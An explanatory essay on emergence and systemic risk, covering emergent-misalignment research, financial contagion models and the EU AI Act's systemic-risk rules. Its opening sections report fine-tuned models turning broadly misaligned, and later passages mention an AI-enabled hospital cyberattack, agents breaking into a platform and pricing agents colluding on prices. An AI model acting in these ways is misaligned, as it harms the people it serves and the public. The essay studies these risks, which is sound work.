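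Stopping early worked less well when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. However, many of the test questions concerned harm and safety, so the test partly measured what the models had just been taught. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

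One explanation for emergent misalignment is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and fine-tuning on bad examples in a narrow domain makes it adopt a malicious one. Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million internal features of GPT-4o and found one that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a related set of features during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features to web texts about villains and domination, although fine-tuning on those texts did not reliably reproduce the misalignment.

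*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a model does not simply learn to write bad code. It found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce general misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They also extracted the internal "direction" associated with misalignment from different fine-tuned models. The directions from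 models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. The difference counts against a single malicious character behind every case, but it does not account for the experiments in which changing one feature turned misalignment on or off.

Researchers also disagree about how easily the effect can be undone. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with about 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw an even faster recovery in a smaller model, but most of it disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. Anyone claiming a quick recovery should therefore check whether the good and bad answers differ in length, though this result does not overturn the finding on GPT-4o.

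Nobody trained these models to praise dictators, so the change is emergent in the sense of being a side effect. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict it, so it was also weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense for those experts at that time.

Emergent misalignment has since become a little less surprising. Like Li and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. These forecasts are still limited. Li and colleagues averaged their results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model. Both choices make the correlation look stronger, although the pattern held across many layers. Their method also ranks prompts within a model that someone has already chosen to fine-tune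 on bad data, whereas a developer with an ordinary-looking dataset needs to know whether it will cause misalignment at all.

### The objection that suddenness and surprise are not emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that most of this research misuses the word. They point out that a computer program may work only once the programmer has added the final loop. Its performance then jumps, but the jump does not make it emergent. At a minimum, they require a coarse-grained description of what happens inside the model that predicts its behaviour. They say the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

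1. **Scaling:** adding more of the same parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work better.
4. **Novel bases:** the system finds new building blocks with which to encode regularities.
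5. **Generalisation:** abilities that arise from one task help with different tasks.

A sudden rise in a test score does not meet the criticality condition unless something inside the model has also reorganised.

They also distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts following simple rules produce something complex. Quartz, for example, produces electricity under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed the atoms for that purpose. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in complexity from its surroundings, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit a vast amount of human writing, so a complex answer may only reflect the complexity of that writing. Good performance alone is therefore poor evidence of emergence, and researchers have to look inside the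 model.

Krakauer and colleagues discuss one candidate, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in Othello. Researchers found that it formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues call this provocative but incomplete evidence, partly because another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics". The toxic persona feature may be a better candidate, since one variable both predicts and controls a wide range of behaviour. But if Li and colleagues are right that the relevant direction changes with the training data, this simple description covers only some cases.

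The objection to equating emergence with surprise is convincing and agrees with the accounts of Bedau and of Carroll and Parola. The list of conditions is less useful as a test, because "at least some" leaves open how many conditions must be met and which ones.

Their low estimate of what models can do has held up less well. Krakauer and colleagues compare language models to calculators, which have many capabilities but no intelligence, and say that nobody has conclusively ruled out memorised data or other shortcuts as the source of the models' apparent abilities. Memorised data is a poor explanation for the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026, because a model cannot copy an unreported flaw from its training data. The comparison with calculators is also odd, since *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most of the models it tested still made errors when adding 20-digit numbers.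 Krakauer and colleagues could reply that they always expected models to exceed people at many tasks, and that intelligence means solving many problems with a few simple ideas. That reply defends their definition of intelligence, but whether a model meets the definition makes no difference to the harm a hospital suffers in a cyberattack.

### Foreseeing an ability and locating a harm

All three uses are relevant to whether people foresee an ability or a change in behaviour, and therefore to how well they can prepare for it. A developer worried that an ability will appear suddenly can record partial successes and run enough trials to detect rare successes. A developer who fine-tunes a model can test it at intermediate stages, on subjects unrelated to the new training data.

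Whether developers predicted a model's abilities doesn't determine whether a harm arises from interaction. If Anthropic had forecast Claude Mythos Preview's skills to the exact month, the attack on the hospitals would still work through the abilities of one model, and only the defenders' readiness would differ. In the interaction case, customers could overpay even if developers had predicted, trained for and measured every pricing agent's abilities.

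## What systemic risk means in finance and complexity science

In finance, "systemic risk" usually means the danger that a whole financial system, rather than a single bank, will stop working. Hacker and colleagues date the formal concept to the economics of the 1980s and 1990s, and report that it entered policy in 1990 through a study of how banks settle payments with one another. Researchers have since extended it to natural hazards, climate change and digital platforms. The main definitions differ on what must be at risk and how the harm must arise.

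### The main definitions

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, define systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, not just individual parts of it. This risk is evident when most or all of the parts move together, which in banking means that failures cluster within a country or across several. The definition does not specify a cause. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* calls it probably the best to date but objects that "breakdown" is vague. For example, it questions whether anyone can tell precisely if the run on the British bank Northern Rock put the financial system at risk of breakdown.

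Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, defines the term more specifically, as the risk that an economic shock sets off a chain of failures among markets or institutions, or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, that makes capital more expensive or harder to obtain. Hacker and colleagues credit Schwarcz with another well-known definition, about "successive losses along a chain" of institutions, but Schwarcz was quoting Kaufman, as one of several inconsistent definitions.

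The EU's legal definition of systemic risk focuses on the damage and doesn't specify a mechanism. Article 2(c) of the regulation governing the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which oversees the EU's financial system, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm both the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance, and the EU's internal market. As amended by the European Union (2019), the definition covers harm to the economy of a single member state.

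The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) applied the term "systemic risk" beyond finance in its 2003 report on emerging risks. It called a risk systemic if it affects the systems society depends on, such as health, transport and telecommunications.

Complexity scientists, who study systems whose many parts affect one another, put more weight on how failures start and spread. In the definitions that Hacker and colleagues collect, Helbing (2013) requires failures that depend on one another and cascade through a network. Renn and colleagues (2022) describe systemic risks as complex, uncertain and ambiguous, with effects that spread to other systems. *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* adds that subtle changes within a system may cause it to collapse.

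| Definition | What has to be at risk | How the harm has to come about |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Scott | An entire system | In any way |
| Schwarcz | The cost or supply of capital | Through a chain of failures or losses |
| European Union (ESRB) | The real economy and the internal market | Through disruption of the financial system |
| OECD | Systems on which society depends | In any way |
| Helbing | Components of a network | Through failures that cascade |
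| Renn and colleagues | Other systems as well as the original one | Through complex effects that cross boundaries |

### What suffers the harm and what causes it

The word "systemic" tends to conflate two ideas, that the system suffers the harm and that the system's structure causes it. The two right-hand columns of the table correspond to these ideas.

An earthquake that destroyed a country's payment centres would harm the financial system even if lending between banks played no part. Conversely, five small firms might bankrupt one another through unpaid bills without noticeably affecting the wider economy. The pricing agents in the interaction case resemble the five firms, since the harm may be limited to their customers. A banking panic combines harm to the whole financial system with harm that spreads through interactions.

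The most common sense of systemic risk in finance and complexity science combines Kaufman and Scott's only requirement, that the whole system is harmed, with Helbing's requirement of a particular kind of cause. It covers risks to a whole system that depend on how its parts are connected. This can be called the interaction-based sense, in contrast to the AI Act's sense, which depends on what the most advanced models can do. The name is slightly misleading, because parts that don't interact can still be connected by depending on the same thing.

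### Systemic and systematic risk

*Systematic* risk is the risk that an investor cannot remove by holding many different assets. Suppose that an investor divides money equally among *n* assets, that each asset's yearly return has a standard deviation of σ, and that the correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the whole portfolio is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If σ is 20% and ρ is 0.25, the portfolio's standard deviation is 20% with one asset and about 11% with ten. It never falls below 10%, however many assets the investor adds. The risk that remains is systematic risk, which exists because some events, such as a recession, affect nearly every asset.

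Schwarcz argues that regulators should leave ordinary market downturns alone, because these downturns help markets return to equilibrium and curb inflation. But the boundary between ordinary downturns and systemic crises is not sharp. Both hit nearly every asset, so diversification protects against neither. A downturn can also turn into a crisis if investors borrowed too much during the preceding boom and have to sell in distress. Kaufman and Scott report that some economists call any shock systemic if it is big enough to hit most of the economy at once, which would include a severe recession.

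### Common exposure

Common exposure can make a joint failure far more likely without changing any one firm's risk, as in the example of the 100 lenders. It also changes the spread of outcomes. For example, ten banks might each have a 0.1 probability of failing in a given year. Their assets could be independent, or they could all hold identical assets, in which case either every bank fails or none does.

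| | Independent assets | Identical assets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the number of failures | 0.9 | 9 |
| Chance that at least one bank fails | 65% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten fail | One in ten billion | One in ten |

Real banks fall in between. Their variance is 0.9(1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two banks' failures, so a modest correlation of 0.2 raises the variance from 0.9 to about 2.5.

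The one advantage of identical assets is that years with no failures are much more common. Whether this compensates for the occasional collapse of every bank depends on how costs grow with the number of failures. If ten failures cost ten times as much as one, the expected cost is the same in both versions. If the cost equals the square of the number of failures, the expected cost is the variance plus the square of the mean, or 1.9 for independent assets and 10 for identical ones. Costs probably grow faster than the number of failures, because healthy banks can take over the customers of one failed bank, but no bank is left to do so when all ten fail.

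Kaufman and Scott argue that common exposure explains most clusters of bank failures in the United States. Banks that had lent to the same farmers, property developers or oil producers failed when that line of business collapsed. They cite a study of 2,955 national bank failures between 1865 and 1936, in which local financial distress was the most frequent cause, while runs and loss of public confidence made up less than 5% of the causes listed. Such lists may understate the links between banks, since one bank's failure can add to the local distress that brings down the next.

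### Contagion

Contagion occurs when one part's failure causes others to fail through the links between them. The most direct link between banks is a loan. A bank's capital, the value of its assets minus its debts, is how much it can lose before it becomes insolvent.

Suppose a bank has capital of 20 and has lent 50 to a single debtor. If the debtor fails and repays nothing, the bank loses 50 and becomes insolvent. If it had instead lent 10 to each of five debtors, one default would leave it with capital of 10, two would use up its capital, and three would make it insolvent. Spreading the loans therefore protects the bank against an isolated failure but not against several at once.

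Whether failures spread also depends on how much a failed debtor can still repay. If the single debtor repaid 90% of the 50, the bank would lose only 5 and survive easily. A chain of failures stops at any bank whose capital exceeds the loss that reaches it.

Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest US bank, failed in 1984 while nearly 2,300 other banks held deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected all its creditors, so no bank lost anything. Kaufman and Scott report that, according to congressional staff calculations, 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had instead lost 60 cents on the dollar. None would have at ten cents, which was still more than twice the actual loss.

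These figures suggest that chains of direct losses are rarer than the popular image of falling dominoes implies. But they cover only losses on loans and deposits, not panics and forced sales, and Kaufman and Scott were writing before the 2007–2009 crisis. The evidence from the Great Depression is also disputed. Schwarcz cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of bank failures in that period to contagion and chains of illiquidity, and another that attributes them mainly to the banks' own weaknesses.

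One bank's failure can also hurt banks that lent it nothing. Depositors may worry about similar banks and withdraw money while they find out which ones are sound. Kaufman and Scott treat this reassessment as a separate kind of systemic risk. It begins with a shared exposure, but the depositors' reaction can spread the trouble to banks without that exposure. In the US evidence they review, the share prices of unaffected banks recovered within a day or two.

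### Networks that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, analyse how the pattern of loans affects contagion. In their model, each of *n* banks normally earns *a* and has to pay *v* to outside creditors, such as depositors, before it repays other banks. That leaves *a* − *v* to spare. One bank then suffers a loss of ε. If the debts between banks are large enough, the outcome depends on whether ε is above or below the spare money in the whole system:

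ε* = *n*(*a* − *v*).

To see why, suppose there are ten banks. Each earns 30, owes outsiders 28, and owes other banks 50, while other banks owe it 50. Each has 2 to spare, so ε* is 20.

Suppose each of ten banks can lose 2 before it defaults. If one loses 15, it falls 13 short of what it owes the others. When every bank lends equally to every other, nine creditors share the shortfall. Each loses about 1.4, which it can cover, so only the first bank defaults. In a ring, where each bank borrows from just one other, the first bank's only creditor bears the whole 13. It covers 2 and falls 11 short on its own debt, the next bank falls 9 short, and so on. Seven banks default, including the first, before the shortfall is small enough for the next one to cover.

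If the first bank loses 25, it falls 23 short. Its nine creditors then lose about 2.6 each, which is more than they can cover, so they default too. The links between banks protected the system from the smaller loss, but they spread the larger one to every bank.

A third arrangement divides the banks into two groups of five, with equal lending inside each group and none between them. Both losses then ruin one group and leave the other untouched.

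| Pattern of lending | Defaults after a loss of 15 | Defaults after a loss of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to every other | 1 | 10 |
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |

No pattern is best for both losses. The separate groups do better after the large loss because more of it falls on the first bank's outside creditors and less on the other banks.

The model also shows how common exposure and contagion combine. If *p* banks suffer the loss at the same time, the threshold falls to *n*(*a* − *v*)/*p*. With two banks hit, it is 10 instead of 20, so losses of 15 each are enough to bring down the fully connected system. A network of lenders that could absorb one member's mistake might collapse if several made the same mistake because they relied on the same model.

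This result is theoretical, and its main version assumes banks of equal size and leaves out panics. In *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013) find a similar reversal using methods ranging from analytical models to real data. In their study, diversification becomes harmful when only about 2% of shocks come from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common.

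### Endogenous feedback

Parts of a system can also harm one another without any debts between them. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses its title term for risk from shocks that a system generates and amplifies internally. This risk arises when individuals both react to their environment and change it through their actions.

Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed violently on its opening day in June 2000. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, but the pushes normally cancel out, and it seems almost impossible that a thousand people would fall into step by chance. On the bridge, though, any small sway made everyone adjust their balance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made them adjust again. Later tests found that the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, and then rose sharply with ten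 more.

A falling market can work in the same way. When prices drop, some traders reach their loss limits and have to sell, which lowers prices further and forces others to sell. Suppose that an outside event lowers a price by 1%, and that every 1% fall triggers sales that lower it by a further *k*%. If *k* is below 1, the total fall is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) per cent.

The fall is 2% if *k* is 0.5 and 10% if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the price keeps falling until something else stops it, such as sellers running out of shares. *k* is likely to be larger when more traders follow the same selling rule, so a market can look stable for years and then become fragile as more of them adopt it.

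The US stock market crash of October 1987 is one of Danielsson and Shin's examples. Many funds used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling shares as prices fell and buying as they rose. Formal programmes covered only about 3% of the market's value. In the three trading days before the crash, the market fell by about 10%. The strategy required sales of around $12 billion, but funds had sold only about $4 billion. They still had the rest to sell when trading opened on Monday 19 October.

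Danielsson and Shin compare ordinary risk management to roulette, where bets do not affect the wheel, and say that a market in crisis is closer to poker. They accept that the roulette view works well enough when traders have diverse opinions and strategies. It fails when most traders hold similar positions, so common exposure often creates the conditions for feedback.

They also claim that endogenous risk does the greatest damage in financial markets. Their three episodes were all chosen for being dramatic, so they illustrate the claim but cannot establish it. The US bank failures that Kaufman and Scott review point more towards shocks from outside the banks, in farming, property and oil. The two views are partly compatible, since a collapse in property prices comes from outside a local bank but may result from feedback among buyers and lenders.

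The pricing agents also meet both of Danielsson and Shin's conditions, because each agent reacts to market prices and helps to set them. The feedback keeps prices steady and high instead of making them crash, so feedback can cause harm without any visible disturbance.

### The regulator's dilemma

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, UK authorities suspended a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. The test was meant to keep each insurer safe, but in a falling market it could have forced many of them to sell shares at the same time.

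*Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* describes how financial oversight has shifted from individual firms towards the whole system, and calls it a "fallacy of composition" to assume that a system is stable if each of its members is stable. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) analyses a case in which protecting each bank conflicts with protecting the system. A bank that diversifies lowers its own probability of failure, but many banks that diversify in similar ways become more likely to fail together.

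For example, suppose two banks each have capital of 20 and invest 100 in assets A and B, whose losses are independent. Each asset has a 10% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 2% chance of losing all of it.

If one bank holds only A and the other only B, either kind of loss ruins the bank that suffers it. Each bank has a 12% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.12², or about 1.4%.

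If both banks hold half of each asset, a 30% fall in one asset means each loses only 15, and they survive. They fail if both assets fall by 30% (a 1% chance) or if at least one becomes worthless (about a 4% chance). Each bank's chance of failing drops from 12% to about 5%. But because they now hold the same portfolio, the chance that both fail rises from 1.4% to about 5%.

Diversification cuts the expected number of failures by more than half, and it is the better choice unless a double failure costs more than six times as much as a single one. A regulator who thinks it costs more than that should prefer the banks to remain different, even though each bank is then more likely to fail.

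If two more independent assets, C and D, are as risky as A and B, one bank can hold A and B while the other holds C and D. Each bank then has a 5% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is only about 0.25%. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes the researchers' proposal as diversification across the whole system. This requires enough unrelated investments and someone to keep the banks' portfolios different, because neither bank has a reason of its own to avoid the other's portfolio.

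The 100 lenders in the shared-model case could face the same dilemma. If the shared model is more accurate than the ones it replaces, each lender makes fewer mistakes, but they all make the same ones. A supervisor who checks only whether each lender's new model is more accurate than its old one will approve all 100 changes.

### Systemic risk without interaction

Suppose that the ten banks with identical assets have never lent to or traded with one another, share no depositors, and do not affect one another in any other way. Each still has a 0.1 chance of failing, and because their assets are identical, if one fails, they all do. This is a systemic risk by Kaufman and Scott's definition, and it would be one by the ESRB's if the ten banks mattered enough to the economy. A risk can therefore be systemic without being emergent in the sense of arising from interaction.

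The chance that all ten banks fail, like the joint risk of the 100 lenders, is emergent only in Wimsatt's sense, which is broader than Bedau's weak emergence.

Under Helbing's definition, common exposure is arguably not systemic, because nothing cascades. That usage is consistent, but it would exclude the kind of event that, on Kaufman and Scott's evidence, ruined most of the US banks that failed in clusters. It would also make it easy to overlook the shared-model case, in which every lender would suffer losses even if regulators had cut all the links between them.

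The two kinds of risk often occur together. Ten banks that fail at once will probably sell assets in a hurry, stop lending and frighten depositors at other banks, so a common exposure may set off contagion and feedback. An analyst can separate the two by asking what would remain if the parts could not affect one another. The lenders would still have their original bad loans, but the pricing agents would no longer face the threat of retaliation and so would have no reason to keep prices high.

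## How AI law and AI safety research define systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to decide which developers of general-purpose models have the heaviest duties. It bases its definition on the abilities of the most advanced models, whereas definitions in finance are usually based on how the parts of a system connect. AI safety researchers often use the term in a third sense, to mean harm to society that can arise even when every AI system works as designed.

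### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(65), which the European Commission reproduces with the Act's other definitions, has four parts. A systemic risk is one that:

1. is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
2. has "a significant impact on the Union market";
3. has that impact either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", on people's health, safety, security or fundamental rights, or on society in general; and
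4. "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model can therefore lose its high-impact capabilities without changing, because competitors have released something better. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. All three companies have since released stronger models. An older model still in use is as dangerous as it was before, unless defences have improved.

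The value chain runs from a model's developer, through the firms that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. If a software company builds a credit-scoring product on a flawed model and sells it to 100 lenders, the flaw reaches all of them. The lenders have a common exposure to the flaw and do not pass it to one another, so the definition does not require contagion.

The single-model case fits the value-chain phrase less well, because the hospitals that the attacker harms need not use the model. The ability to attack still passes down the chain, and that is evidently enough under the code, which lists cyber offence as a systemic risk.

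Hacker and colleagues object to the requirement that a systemic risk have an impact on the Union market. If that means an economic impact, then discrimination or damage to democratic debate qualifies only through its indirect costs. They prefer a broader reading, in which the Union market is a legal construction that includes fundamental rights. The wording partly supports this reading, because it lists negative effects on fundamental rights as one way a market impact can arise. Still, economic loss is a poor measure of the harm done by a racist hiring tool, and Hacker and colleagues would rather delete the requirement.

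### What makes a risk "specific" to advanced models

More cases depend on the word "specific" than on any other word in the definition, and Hacker and colleagues identify three possible readings of it. Suppose an older model has a 1% chance per year of enabling a cyberattack that costs €10 billion, and the newest models have a 10% chance. The expected loss is €100 million a year for the older model and €1 billion a year for the newest. Suppose also that both old and new models have a 5% chance per year of causing €10 billion of bad lending, an expected loss of €500 million a year.

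| Reading of "specific" | Cyberattack | Bad lending |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most advanced models carry this kind of risk | Not systemic, because older models carry it too | Not systemic, for the same reason |
| The risk is much greater in the most advanced models | Systemic, because the expected loss is ten times as large | Not systemic, because the expected loss is the same |
| The risk comes from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if others share it | Systemic | Systemic |

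Hacker and colleagues prefer the most inclusive reading but conclude that the middle one prevails. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which suggests that risk is a matter of degree, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. In its guidelines, the Commission also assumes that high-impact capabilities are specific to the most advanced models and exclude ordinary abilities such as producing text.

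On the middle reading, even a very large risk can fall outside the definition because it is the same or smaller in the newest models. For example, Hacker and colleagues cite hallucination rates (how often a model presents false information as fact) of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4.

A more advanced model may state its errors more convincingly. If people acted on 30% of GPT-3.5's false answers and 50% of GPT-4's, the share of all answers that misled someone would rise from 12% to 14.5%, even though GPT-4 made fewer errors. Whether hallucination is a systemic risk would then depend on how readily people believe a model, which accuracy tests do not measure.

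Hacker and colleagues also argue that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. The point about wide use is weak because it concerns reach rather than capability, and a less advanced model with as many users could discriminate against as many people. Research on whether more advanced models are more biased is mixed. Some of the studies they cite found that implicit bias increases with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models, while others found that larger models with suitable further training show less explicit bias.

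### Which models the rules cover

All developers of general-purpose models have transparency and copyright duties. Only those whose models have systemic risk must also assess and mitigate that risk, under Article 55.

Comparing every new model with all its rivals would be laborious, so the Act uses a computing threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token of training data. By that estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, at about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, while a model half that size trained on the same data would fall below it, at 6 × 10²⁴.

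Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it presents none (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). It is less clear whether a developer could rely on strong safeguards instead. Hacker and colleagues think the law should not classify an advanced model as systemically risky if near-perfect safeguards remove that risk. They therefore read the Act as requiring an actual systemic risk as well as high-impact capabilities.

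The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of models above it. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the Act's criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the number of businesses and individuals who use the model, its autonomy and its access to tools. A popular but technically unremarkable model, like the one that the 100 lenders share, might therefore be designated because of its impact. Its developer would then have to assess systemic risks, even though these are by definition specific to capabilities that the model lacks.

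*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, by Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), examines a protein-design model that may not be covered by the rules at all. They judge, subjectively by their own account, that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though some researchers they cite doubt that such tools add much to the danger. The Commission can designate models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and Annex XIII names biological sequences as an example of a model's input. But under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, whereas ESM3 works with proteins.

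Qureshi and colleagues state that even ESM3's smallest version, which anyone can download, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. This figure looks too high, because the usual estimate for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 771 billion tokens is about 6.5 × 10²¹. The smallest version may therefore fail the guidelines' computation test as well as their language test. The guidelines do not bind the courts, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

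The threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs who led the code's drafting expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. The Act lets the Commission do so through delegated acts, which change technical details without a new law (text at ai-act-law.eu). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, changed parts of the Act in 2026 but left the threshold at 10²⁵.

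### Harms that nobody could foresee

The definition covers negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". A harm that no competent developer could have predicted falls outside the definition only until it first happens. After that, it is actual, and similar harms become foreseeable. This exclusion matters a great deal if the first occurrence is large and irreversible, but little if the harm starts small and developers can correct it.

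A risk is also "reasonably foreseeable" if a careful developer would have found it, even if the actual developer never looked. For example, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment before researchers reported it in 2025, but a developer who fine-tunes a model on insecure code today could have read about the danger more than a year ago.

A risk can also meet the definition if its impact is "due to their reach", where "their" most naturally refers to the models. This wording does not require the impact to be foreseeable. If millions of businesses depend on a model, its failure could have a significant impact on the market whether or not anyone predicted how it would fail.

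As worded, the definition can cover an unforeseeable harm. Once the harm had occurred, a court could conclude that it had been a systemic risk all along, provided that it was also specific to high-impact capabilities and could spread down the value chain.

Reach is of limited help to a developer before a harm occurs, because nobody can estimate the probability and severity of a harm that nobody has imagined, or check whether it is specific to advanced models. Reach can still justify general precautions that do not require a description of the harm, such as monitoring how people use a model and keeping the ability to withdraw it quickly.

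### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes systemic risk in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways. Appendix 1 of its safety chapter lists three "essential characteristics" from the Act: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and this impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

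The same appendix lists six "contributing characteristics", which inform the assessment but are not strict requirements:

- The risk grows with a model's capabilities, or appears only in the most capable models.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger chain reactions or other systemic risks.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
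- A few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

Chain reactions are therefore optional. Helbing's definition from complexity science, in contrast, requires failures that cascade through a network but does not mention the capabilities of any part, so a risk could meet either definition without meeting the other.

Developers who sign the Code must always assess four specified risks:

- **Weapons:** a model helps someone to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to an accident of that kind.
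- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, as in the single-model case.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Beyond the four risks they must always assess, developers list risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, analyse each one, and decide which are systemic. Discrimination, false content and environmental damage can count as systemic risks only through this process. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension during the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to risks such as discrimination. They doubt that developers will pay much attention to risks outside the four.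 That worry is plausible, since a developer must assess cyber offence but can decide that discrimination is not specific to advanced models and therefore not systemic.

Under the Code, developers should also apply the precautionary principle where scientific data are not yet sufficient for a complete assessment, and identify risks by extrapolating from current trends in research and model adoption. This helps with risks that people can describe but not measure, though not with risks that nobody has thought of.

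Information from actual use may fill part of that gap. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports on a July meeting between the Commission's AI Office and companies that had signed the Code. The AI Office said that analysis of how people use a model can be part of monitoring after release and feed into the assessment of systemic risk. The assessment could then include a harm that tests had missed, once that harm began to appear.

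The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them by requesting information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Reporting after an accident also has gaps. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that developers had to report a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not have to report future incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Overcharging many thousands of customers by a few euros each does not obviously fit any of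 these categories.

### Interacting systems in the Code and Recital 110

The European Commission's Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, come into conflict with them, or fail to coordinate with them. The list also includes "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems" as a separate item.

These items are possible causes of a systemic risk, and a developer who finds one still has to link it to an effect with all three essential characteristics. Pricing agents could well affect the Union market if enough sellers used them. But much simpler learning programs have also reached high prices in experiments, so the risk may not be specific to advanced models. It would be specific to them if tests showed that the most advanced agents kept prices high far more often, or in many more kinds of market, than simpler programs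 did.

The Code's testing rules focus on one model at a time. Developers must test a model with the tools and surrounding software they expect people to use with it. Appendix 3, which sets the standards for these tests, does not require developers to run agents from several firms in one market, so a developer could follow it fully and never observe the behaviour that makes the pricing agents harmful.

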